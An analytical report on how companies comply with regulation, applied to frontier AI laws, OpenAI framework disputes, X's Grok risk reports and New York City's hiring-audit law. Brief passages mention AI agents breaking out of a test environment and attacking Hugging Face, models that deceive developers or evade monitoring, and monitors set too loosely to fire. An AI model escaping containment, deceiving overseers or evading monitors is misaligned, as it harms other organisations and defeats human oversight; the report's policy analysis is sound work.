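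Companies also depend on the approval of people who can't fine them. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) uses the term "social licence" for the degree to which local communities, interest groups and the wider society accept a company and what it does. Nobody formally issues this licence, but the public enforces it indirectly through bad publicity, boycotts, lawsuits and pressure on politicians. One mill manager told the researchers, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist."

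Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, and the US states of Washington and Georgia. The mills used similar technology, which made them easier to compare. The researchers did about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, environmental activists and others. A companion article, *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), compared the mills' water pollution in 1998 and 1999.

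The researchers sorted the mills into five groups by management style before analysing the pollution data: environmental laggards, reluctant compliers, committed compliers, environmental strategists and true believers. Reluctant compliers try to meet the legal minimum, but they interpret their permits narrowly and take occasional short cuts unless regulators watch them closely. Committed compliers take the rules seriously and build in a margin of safety. Strategists and true believers often do more than the law requires.

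Regulation had greatly reduced the industry's pollution over the previous decades, mainly by making mills install expensive equipment. But it didn't explain most of the remaining differences between mills. American regulators had a reputation for harsher enforcement, yet American mills were as likely to be in the bottom half of the sample as in the top half. Nine North American mills discharged, on average, only 38% of the organic pollution their permits allowed. Management style was more closely related to performance, with a correlation of 0.76 for organic pollution, where 1 would be a perfect match.

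Two American mills in the same state show how social pressure might produce such differences. One was on a city waterfront, in view of office workers and commuters, and its environmental manager met activist groups two or three times a month. When a pipe carrying treated waste burst, the company contained the foam and called both the regulator and the community. The other mill was the main employer in a small, isolated town and faced much less scrutiny. The city mill was among the three lowest dischargers of organic pollution in the sample. The isolated mill was among the three highest, although it belonged to a larger company with healthy profits.

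But managers respond to pressure differently. One mill spent $13 million on odour controls that no law required, after residents had made 300 to 350 complaints a year. A New Zealand mill, which had the sample's worst record on two of the three pollutants, fought a Greenpeace campaign with court injunctions and its own publicity. Firms are also limited by what they can afford. A Canadian mill invested $1 billion in new facilities and stopped using chlorine, but its paper was more expensive and less white, and mounting losses forced it to retreat.

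The study gives stronger evidence for the range of motives than for how much each one matters. The sample was too small to separate their effects statistically, and the researchers couldn't quantify social pressure. Mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s also tended to have more ambitious management styles later, so some of the apparent effect of attitudes may be due to money. The worst companies are also the most likely to refuse researchers access.

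It is also unclear how well the social licence works for AI safety. Neighbours can smell a pulp mill's pollution, but outsiders have no such sign that a developer has skipped a test. Gunningham and colleagues found that social pressure works only if people can identify a harm and organise against it, and if politicians, courts or customers then respond. The same researchers later studied trucking, where this pressure fell short (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, 2009).

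Disclosure laws can expose a firm's hidden problems to public pressure. Some mill managers in British Columbia feared that pressure more than the regulator, so they paid close attention to a scorecard on which the province published companies' environmental records. System cards could have a similar effect by giving journalists, employees and rival developers something to criticise. Developers also send California confidential summaries of internal risks, but these can't have this effect unless someone reveals them.

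### Five responses to pressure

A company under pressure can do more than comply or refuse. In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), the management scholar Christine Oliver listed five responses, from the most passive to the most active.

A developer that acquiesces adopts the tests a regulator wants. One that compromises accepts part of the demand or bargains over it, as xAI did by signing only the safety chapter of the EU Code. Avoidance includes keeping a model out of a market to escape that market's rules, and hiding unchanged practices behind formal policies, a form of decoupling. A developer that defies a requirement ignores it or challenges it openly, for instance in court. Manipulation means trying to change the demand itself or the people making it, and Oliver includes ordinary lobbying in this category. A developer can combine these responses. Anthropic supported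 SB 53 and later drafted a federal bill that would override parts of the state laws.

Oliver proposed ten conditions that affect how strongly an organisation resists. She derived them from theory and did not test them on data. Applied to a large frontier developer in December 2026, they give a mixed picture:

| Condition | Resistance is more likely when | The developer's situation | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
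| Social approval | Complying earns little approval | Governments and the public worry about AI dangers | Compliance |
| Economic gain | Complying costs money | Testing can delay a release | Resistance |
| Number of demands | Several bodies make conflicting demands | The EU and three states have rules; the White House opposes many state AI laws | Resistance |
| Dependence | The company doesn't need those making the demands | It needs access to large markets | Compliance |
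| Fit with goals | The demand conflicts with the company's aims | Testing fits its published safety goals but may conflict with its launch plans | Either |
| Loss of discretion | The company loses control over its decisions | California lets it choose its tests; the Commission can judge its methods inadequate | Compliance in California, resistance in the EU |
| Legal force | Sanctions are weak | Maximum fines are far larger in the EU | Compliance in the EU, resistance in California |
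| Spread of the practice | Few others comply | Most leading developers publish frameworks | Compliance |
| Uncertainty | The future is predictable | The technology and the law are changing quickly | Compliance |
| Connections | Organisations have few ties to one another | Developers share evaluators, investors and former staff | Compliance |

More of these conditions favour compliance than resistance, but counting them would be misleading because Oliver gave them no weights. Only two of them differ between California and the EU. California leaves a developer more freedom, which favours compliance, but threatens it less, which favours resistance. Without evidence on which condition matters more, we can't predict from the theory where the developer will resist more.

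Oliver's prediction about uncertainty is also doubtful. He expected organisations to conform when the future was unclear, because conforming would protect them. But a developer that thinks Congress may soon override the state laws could reasonably wait before spending money on compliance.

### Responsive regulation

A regulator can affect how willing a company is to comply. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that regulators should neither always punish nor always persuade. Punishing every mistake can antagonise companies that would have cooperated, while always persuading lets calculating companies take advantage. The book recommends tit-for-tat, a strategy that is "provokable but forgiving". The regulator cooperates at first, punishes a company that stops cooperating, and relents when the company improves.

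Ayres and Braithwaite pictured a regulator's available measures as an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, where the regulator handles most cases, and the harshest sanctions are at the narrow top. The two argued that the harsher the sanctions at the top, the less often a regulator needs to use them. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission might start with informal discussions, then send a formal request for information, evaluate the model itself, impose a fine, and finally restrict access to the model.

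Escalation can make skipping tests unprofitable even before the regulator imposes a fine. The developer in the worked example saves about $19 million by skipping a week of tests. If the Commission then demanded detailed evidence for each of its next three models, and answering cost $10 million each time, the developer would lose about $11 million overall. This effect depends on repeated dealings with the regulator, which are likely when a company releases new models often. Escalation would be less of a deterrent to a company that planned to leave the market after one release.

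The main objection is that many regulators can't escalate credibly. To do so, they need enough staff to find violations, enough evidence to prove them, political support, and a sanction they are willing to use. Ayres and Braithwaite's own figures show how much a regulator's toughness can vary. The American workplace safety agency proposed no penalties above $100,000 during President Reagan's first term but 57 during his second. A company deciding whether to comply has to guess how tough its regulator will be.

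California has few ways to escalate against a developer that doesn't comply. The attorney general can ask questions, warn the developer and sue, but SB 53 provides no licence to revoke. The European Commission can go much further, up to restricting a model, but that power may be hard to use. If thousands of businesses depend on the model, restricting it would hurt them as well as its developer, so the developer may doubt that the Commission would do it.

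Close cooperation also creates a risk that the regulator will start to serve the companies it oversees. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a formal role in regulation. The state frontier laws give these groups little formal role.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the company fails to. SB 53 comes close to this, but no official has to approve a developer's framework, so a reluctant company can keep its commitments modest. The pulp mills, by contrast, often had to file their own plans for reducing pollution, and Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton describe regulators reviewing and sometimes renegotiating these plans before they became binding.

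### Where the theories disagree

Several of these theories can explain why a developer complied in a particular case, but they are easier to tell apart when they predict different patterns across companies, laws and time.

If expected penalties are the main influence, a developer should put more effort into costly European requirements than into costly Californian ones. If its managers act mainly from a sense of duty, the difference should be small. This comparison is hard to make for safety testing, because a developer can reuse its European test results in California. Requirements that exist in only one place, or models that a company releases only in America, would give clearer evidence.

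If deterrence explains most compliance, companies of similar size that face similar costs under the same law should behave similarly. The pulp-mill research suggests that they would still differ widely, in line with their managers' attitudes. To test this, researchers would need to classify those attitudes using evidence from before the law. Otherwise they might call a company committed simply because it had complied.

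Comparing how developers handle public and confidential duties can also help show whether they comply to avoid penalties or to protect their social licence. A state office knows when a developer's confidential summary is late, but the public doesn't. Developers that fear penalties should therefore take as much care over these summaries as over public documents with the same penalty, while developers that care mainly about their social licence should take more care over the public documents.

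The theories also differ on what happens if enforcement weakens, for example because an attorney general loses interest or a federal law seems likely to replace the state ones. Companies that comply out of fear should cut back soon afterwards, starting with the most expensive duties, while those that think the law is legitimate should change more slowly. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, suggested a pattern between these two. He estimated that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the 5% got caught. If developers behave the same way, visible cheating by one company could spread to others that had been willing to comply.

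Finally, the effect of a first fine should depend on why the company broke the rule. A calculating company should comply more afterwards, and so should its competitors, because they would all raise their estimates of the probability of being punished. A company that objects on principle might instead share less with the regulator and contest every request. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach also implies that a fine should produce more cooperation if the company has ignored earlier warnings than if it received none.

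## Compliance with the letter of a requirement

When the requirement is to write and follow a policy, the easiest way for a developer to comply may be to produce a carefully worded document. Organisational researchers have studied this response since the 1970s, and by December 2026 there were three well-documented cases involving AI: two complaints about OpenAI under California's law, and the risk reports that the social media platform X files under an EU law.

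### How policy and practice come apart

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation of compliance on paper in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt many formal structures, such as planning offices and written procedures, because the people they depend on see these as signs of good management. A school needs certified teachers and an approved curriculum to keep its funding, whether or not these improve its lessons. If a procedure gets in the way of the work, staff may do the job as they see fit while the procedure stays on file, and managers avoid inspecting closely enough to expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It doesn't require bad faith, because managers may sincerely trust their staff to do the job well.

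Companies can also influence how judges interpret a law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying how an employer could show that it did not discriminate. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman traced how employers responded by creating anti-discrimination offices and policies, which were visible signs of compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such policies as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether they worked.

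Something similar could happen with Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. The leading developers largely determine the state of the art. If all of them published thin assessments of a particular risk, the Commission would find it harder to argue that any one of them had fallen short.

Vague law gives companies room to define compliance, but companies can also follow the exact wording of a precise law in a way that defeats its purpose. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, called this creative compliance. One of her subjects was Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Accounting rules at the time let a company leave a partnership's debts off its balance sheet if outside investors supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital. A company could find an outsider to supply the 3%, carry most of the remaining risk itself,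 and report much lower debts than it had.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't do what its policy requires, as when a developer promises biological tests and skips them. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose, as when a developer runs every promised test but the questions are too easy to reveal a dangerous model. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling was becoming more common, because audits and reporting duties make it harder to ignore a policy. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework would notice skipped tests but not tests that were too easy.

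### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the dispute depended on the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The disputed wording is in a table of the risks and safeguards for each level of capability. For models with "High" cyber capability, which could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect the company against a model that deceives its developers or works against them while staff are using it. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy, but in the neighbouring column on risks, OpenAI warned that a model able to bypass its technical controls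 could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy here means the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the thresholds on all three cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule out High cyber capability and treated the model as High. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the kind of safeguards report its framework describes. In a note, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

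*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests (indirect measures of the ability) and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before release.

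The framework's wording supports the critics' reading. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked category. If the cyber safeguards applied only to that same combination, listing them separately would add little. OpenAI could answer that it turned a "potential" response into a firm requirement for cyber.

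OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has support from a hostile reviewer. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, calls the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety". But it says only that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, and notes that they might also depend on long-range autonomy.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this. The evidence in the system card is mixed:

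- The model passed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Testers at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.
- It solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular.

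OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability because it could not rule that out. It faced a similar uncertainty about autonomy, but treated the model as lacking autonomy on the basis of proxy tests and expert judgment. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber capability, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading of the framework.

OpenAI could also have amended the framework before the launch, as SB 53 allows, but it would have had to explain publicly why it was narrowing a safeguard just as it released its first model classified as High capability in cybersecurity.

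### The missing risk tiers

The next complaint involved a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026. It is OpenAI's official safety framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. It covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

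In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in each category, but had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The models' system cards instead used the Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category.

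OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices met particular legal requirements.

OpenAI had promised less than Forlini's summary suggests. It set out tiers for only three of the four categories and described its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. It committed to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publishing details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". It did not clearly promise to publish a tier for every model.

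A comparison of the two frameworks shows where the missing tiers matter:

| Category in the newer framework | Tiers | Closest category in the Preparedness Framework | Can a reader infer the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Cybersecurity | Mostly, because Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| CBRN weapons | Three | Biological and chemical | Mostly, for biological and chemical weapons |
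| Harmful manipulation | None | None | There is no tier to infer |
| Loss of control | Three, largely exploratory | None, though AI self-improvement overlaps with it | No |

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cyber under the Preparedness Framework. The definition of Critical is almost identical to that of Tier 3, so leaving out the cyber tier withheld little information from readers. Leaving out the loss-of-control tier withheld more, because OpenAI's tiers for that risk cover a model's ability to deceive people, evade monitoring and take unauthorised action, which readers can't work out from a cyber or biological rating.

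If OpenAI assessed these models for loss of control under its legal framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment. If it didn't assess them, it would have to argue that an assessment was not "appropriate and practicable". That would be hard to argue for Astra, which the company released less than two months after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have run relevant tests and reported them under other headings. The complaint would then be more about labels and disclosure than a failure to test, and OpenAI might have done serious safety work while breaching the letter of its own framework.

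Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it released just before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed commitments are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher names only one framework each for Google and xAI, so keeping separate documents may not be a universal practice.

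OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping two documents. On the web page announcing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it explained that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company penalized for every ambitious goal it missed might stop publishing such goals. But the separation also moves the detailed promises out of the document that is most clearly enforceable by law. If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose again, OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness Framework was no longer its legal framework. It would still have to avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either document.

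### X's risk reports and Grok

A company can also leave a risky product out of its assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law from the AI Act, requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce their systemic risks each year. X offers its users Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this resulted in at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

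Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. A report written before Grok launched in November 2023 could not have covered it, but later ones could have. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. X might argue that Grok is a separate service. The European Commission was still investigating, and it may define more clearly what counts as a related system.

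Even apart from Grok, the reports understated the danger. X interpreted the protection of minors mainly as checking users' ages and controlling children's access to the platform. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item" because the company considered its controls adequate. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In the last quarter of that year, the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

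X therefore met the most visible part of its duty by producing a report every year. A regulator who checked only that the reports arrived would have missed the problem, as would an auditor who checked the accuracy of each statement but accepted X's choice of which services to assess. The state frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem by tying coverage to computing power rather than letting developers choose which products to assess, but a developer can still dispute whether an updated model counts as new.

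Gallagher describes a similar dispute over Google's own framework, which commits the company to evaluating updates that bring "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, raising its score on a difficult reasoning test to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said Google had also run additional evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update. Gallagher infers, without direct evidence, that Deep Think had already been running on an unannounced new model.

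### The incentive to promise less

A company that must follow its own rules takes a legal risk with every precise promise, even if it intends to keep them all. Suppose a developer makes 20 commitments about each release and has a 2% chance of accidentally missing any one of them. It would miss at least one in about a third of its releases. With four releases a year, it would have about an 80% chance of at least one breach. A cautious lawyer would recommend cutting the list to five commitments, which would lower that yearly chance to about a third even if the developer did the same testing.

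California's fine gives a large developer only a weak reason to do this. The 20 commitments would lead to an average of 1.6 breaches a year. If each breach counted as one violation, the fines would average at most $1.6 million a year, so the bad publicity would probably matter more.

Precise promises are much easier for outsiders to check. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. If xAI had promised only an "appropriate" level of honesty, nobody outside the company could have identified the apparent breach. But a numerical limit can also encourage a company to aim just below it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, although the score alone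 can't prove that xAI aimed for it.

It is less clear that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

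Both explanations concern competition rather than SB 53. Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in a separate document, so the pause commitment probably created little liability under the California law. Dropping it also made the policy weaker rather than vaguer, since readers could see exactly which promise Anthropic had removed. The law may still have influenced the decision, but the timing is poor evidence of that.

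OpenAI's framework was vague well before 2026. AI Lab Watch criticised the April 2025 version for requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk without explaining how much assurance would be enough. An earlier version had promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the company's evaluations, but the April version provided for outside review only if OpenAI thought a release warranted it. California's legislature passed SB 53 five months later.

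The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for legal compliance seem less specific than their voluntary ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, ties particular safeguards to High capability, while its legal document rules out deployment if the remaining risk exceeds an "acceptable" level. But the legal document also covers loss of control and manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track as separate categories. Two companies are too few to establish a trend. Comparing the frameworks of developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold would give better evidence, because SB 53 requires only the larger ones to follow a framework.

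Gallagher thinks the solution is to stop companies from writing the standards they must meet. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator. Dean Ball, a policy analyst she cites for the opposing view, considers it a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, for much the same reason as the Carnegie Endowment report. Accounting-style standards would not prevent all evasion, as Enron showed, but they would stop a company from defining its own test and then declaring that it passed.

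### Locks on nuclear weapons

A physical safeguard can be as ineffective as a written one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without a code from a higher authority. Similar controls later spread to other weapons. Some military officers objected that a missing code could prevent a launch in wartime.

Bruce Blair, a launch officer for Minuteman nuclear missiles in the 1970s, claimed in a 2004 article that Strategic Air Command had installed the missiles' locks and then set all the codes to zeros. According to Blair, crews had to check that the dials showed only zeros as part of the launch checklist, and this continued until 1977. He reported that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had promoted the locks, was shocked when Blair told him.

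The Air Force denied the claim in a statement that *Foreign Policy* reported in January 2014, saying that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair had first-hand experience of the launch procedures but may have misunderstood or misremembered them, while the Air Force had reason to deny an embarrassing failure. Without the original procedures or other independent evidence, his account remains plausible but unproven.

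If Blair was right, an inspector who counted the locks would have found perfect compliance. Only someone who knew the codes could have discovered that the locks gave no protection. An AI developer could similarly install a system to monitor its models but set the threshold so high that the alarm almost never went off.

### When paper compliance becomes real

Rules that make companies write their own plans can still change what the companies do. The economist Lori Bennear studied one such policy in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). During the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants by law to study how they used toxic chemicals and to write plans for reducing pollution. The plants could generally choose their own goals and methods, much as SB 53 lets developers design their own frameworks.

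Bennear used data on about 31,000 plants to compare changes in pollution in states that required planning with changes elsewhere. Comparing changes rather than levels helped her account for lasting differences between plants. She found that the planning laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30%. The plants also became more likely to change their production methods to prevent pollution. But the effect faded, and after about six years Bennear could no longer detect it.

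Plants may have made the cheapest improvements first and then run out of cheap ones. Managers may also have begun to repeat the planning without much thought, or plants in other states may have caught up. Plants reported their own pollution figures, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting. States that adopted planning laws may also have differed from other states in ways that Bennear could not fully measure.

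The result is encouraging for SB 53, but pollution planning had two advantages over AI safety planning. A plant that wastes less of a chemical often saves money, so a manager forced to look for savings may be glad to act on them. Looking for dangerous capabilities is more likely to cost a developer money by delaying a release. Regulators could also compare plants by the pounds of chemicals they released each year, while AI developers have no common measure of how much risk their models create.

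András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes how a policy adopted for show can come to guide an organisation's decisions through changes in its staff. It examines a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted formulas for allocating its budget. At first the formulas were largely for show, and senior officials continued to allocate money by their own judgment and informal bargaining. To keep up appearances, however, the agency needed people who could work with the formulas. It hired staff who believed in them, and as these staff gained influence and older officials left, the agency began to use the formulas to allocate money.

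The same thing could happen at an AI company that hires evaluators mainly to produce documents for regulators. Those evaluators may care about safety, notice when the company ignores its own framework, and eventually gain the authority to delay a release. Tilcsik studied only one agency, so his work shows how this change can happen, not how often. The change also depends on the new staff staying and gaining power, and an AI company could lose its safety staff or leave them in a compliance office with no influence over launches.

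OpenAI's internal monitoring has changed since the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, although the law may not be the reason. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards for internal deployment. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, a substantial expense that suggests the monitoring did not exist only on paper.

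OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company was monitoring all internal deployments in which models used tools and had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI attributed the stronger safeguards to lessons from the Hugging Face incident. The earlier framework and the February complaint may have made these changes easier by identifying internal deployment as a risk and putting staff to work on it, but OpenAI adopted the costly measures only after its models had attacked another company.

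## Late and missing compliance

Whether a company published a document on time should be easier to measure than whether the document was any good, provided outsiders know who had to publish and by when. In New York City, employers largely decide for themselves whether the law on hiring software applies to them, and researchers who searched hundreds of company websites couldn't say how many had broken it. A public registry of American clinical trials lists the relevant dates, so researchers know fairly precisely how many reports are late or missing. The evidence on frontier AI developers is more like the evidence from New York.

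### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that employers use to score or select job applicants. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software. The city can impose fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

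The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

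For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

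Only about 5% of the employers had published an audit. The citywide share may be even lower, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found. Most of the others on the list hired Cornell graduates, so the sample is also weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The count of notices may be too low, because the students didn't apply for jobs and so couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

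### Why a missing report need not be a violation

The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and have different duties because one gives the score 60% of the weight and the other gives it 40%, and outsiders can't see those weights.

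Wright and colleagues listed seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may use no such tool, not know about the law, have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have completed an audit and decided not to publish it. It may also have sent its notice to applicants by email or post, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Because only some of these are violations, the public can't tell whether an employer without a report has complied, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

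Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Stopping is a lawful way to avoid an audit and may even protect applicants, but someone checking the company's website couldn't tell whether it had stopped or was ignoring the law.

Employers have this much discretion partly because industry lobbied for it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the city's draft rules and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them. Groves and colleagues concluded that the narrow definition led most companies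 to consider their tools exempt.

Employers also had a reason to hide unfavourable audits. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine for a year-long violation is $547,500. If publishing a bad audit raised the chance of a $10 million judgment by ten percentage points, it would cost the employer $1 million on average, so not publishing would be cheaper even if the fine were certain.

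The published audits fit this explanation but don't prove it. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although several auditors believed that many or even most tools on the market would fall below that level. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios from its website before the study began. The employer didn't reply to the researchers and may simply have stopped using the tool.

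In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough for an audit to count toward the 53%.

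Gerchick and colleagues also looked for late compliance. Of the 25 reports they had found from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that an employer keeps using a tool. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools, and the researchers may have missed some reports. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the city kept no central collection, so nobody could later check when the old one had appeared unless someone had saved a copy.

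Many of the audits that employers did publish were incomplete. In 86% of them, auditors left out the legally required date on which the employer first used the tool. In 83%, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The figure fell to 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones. One auditor had tested a tool on randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

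### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, during the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

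The 32 companies were not typical employers, because the department had taken them from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The check therefore missed every employer that had published nothing. The 17 possible violations concerned issues such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the employer posted the results. They don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company can have several violations and the Comptroller called these violations only potential.

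The department relied mainly on complaints, but the Comptroller found that many complaints would never have reached it. Auditors posing as complainants called the city's public hotline, and operators misdirected 75% of their calls. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The department had also made little use of the technical experts available to it from another city agency.

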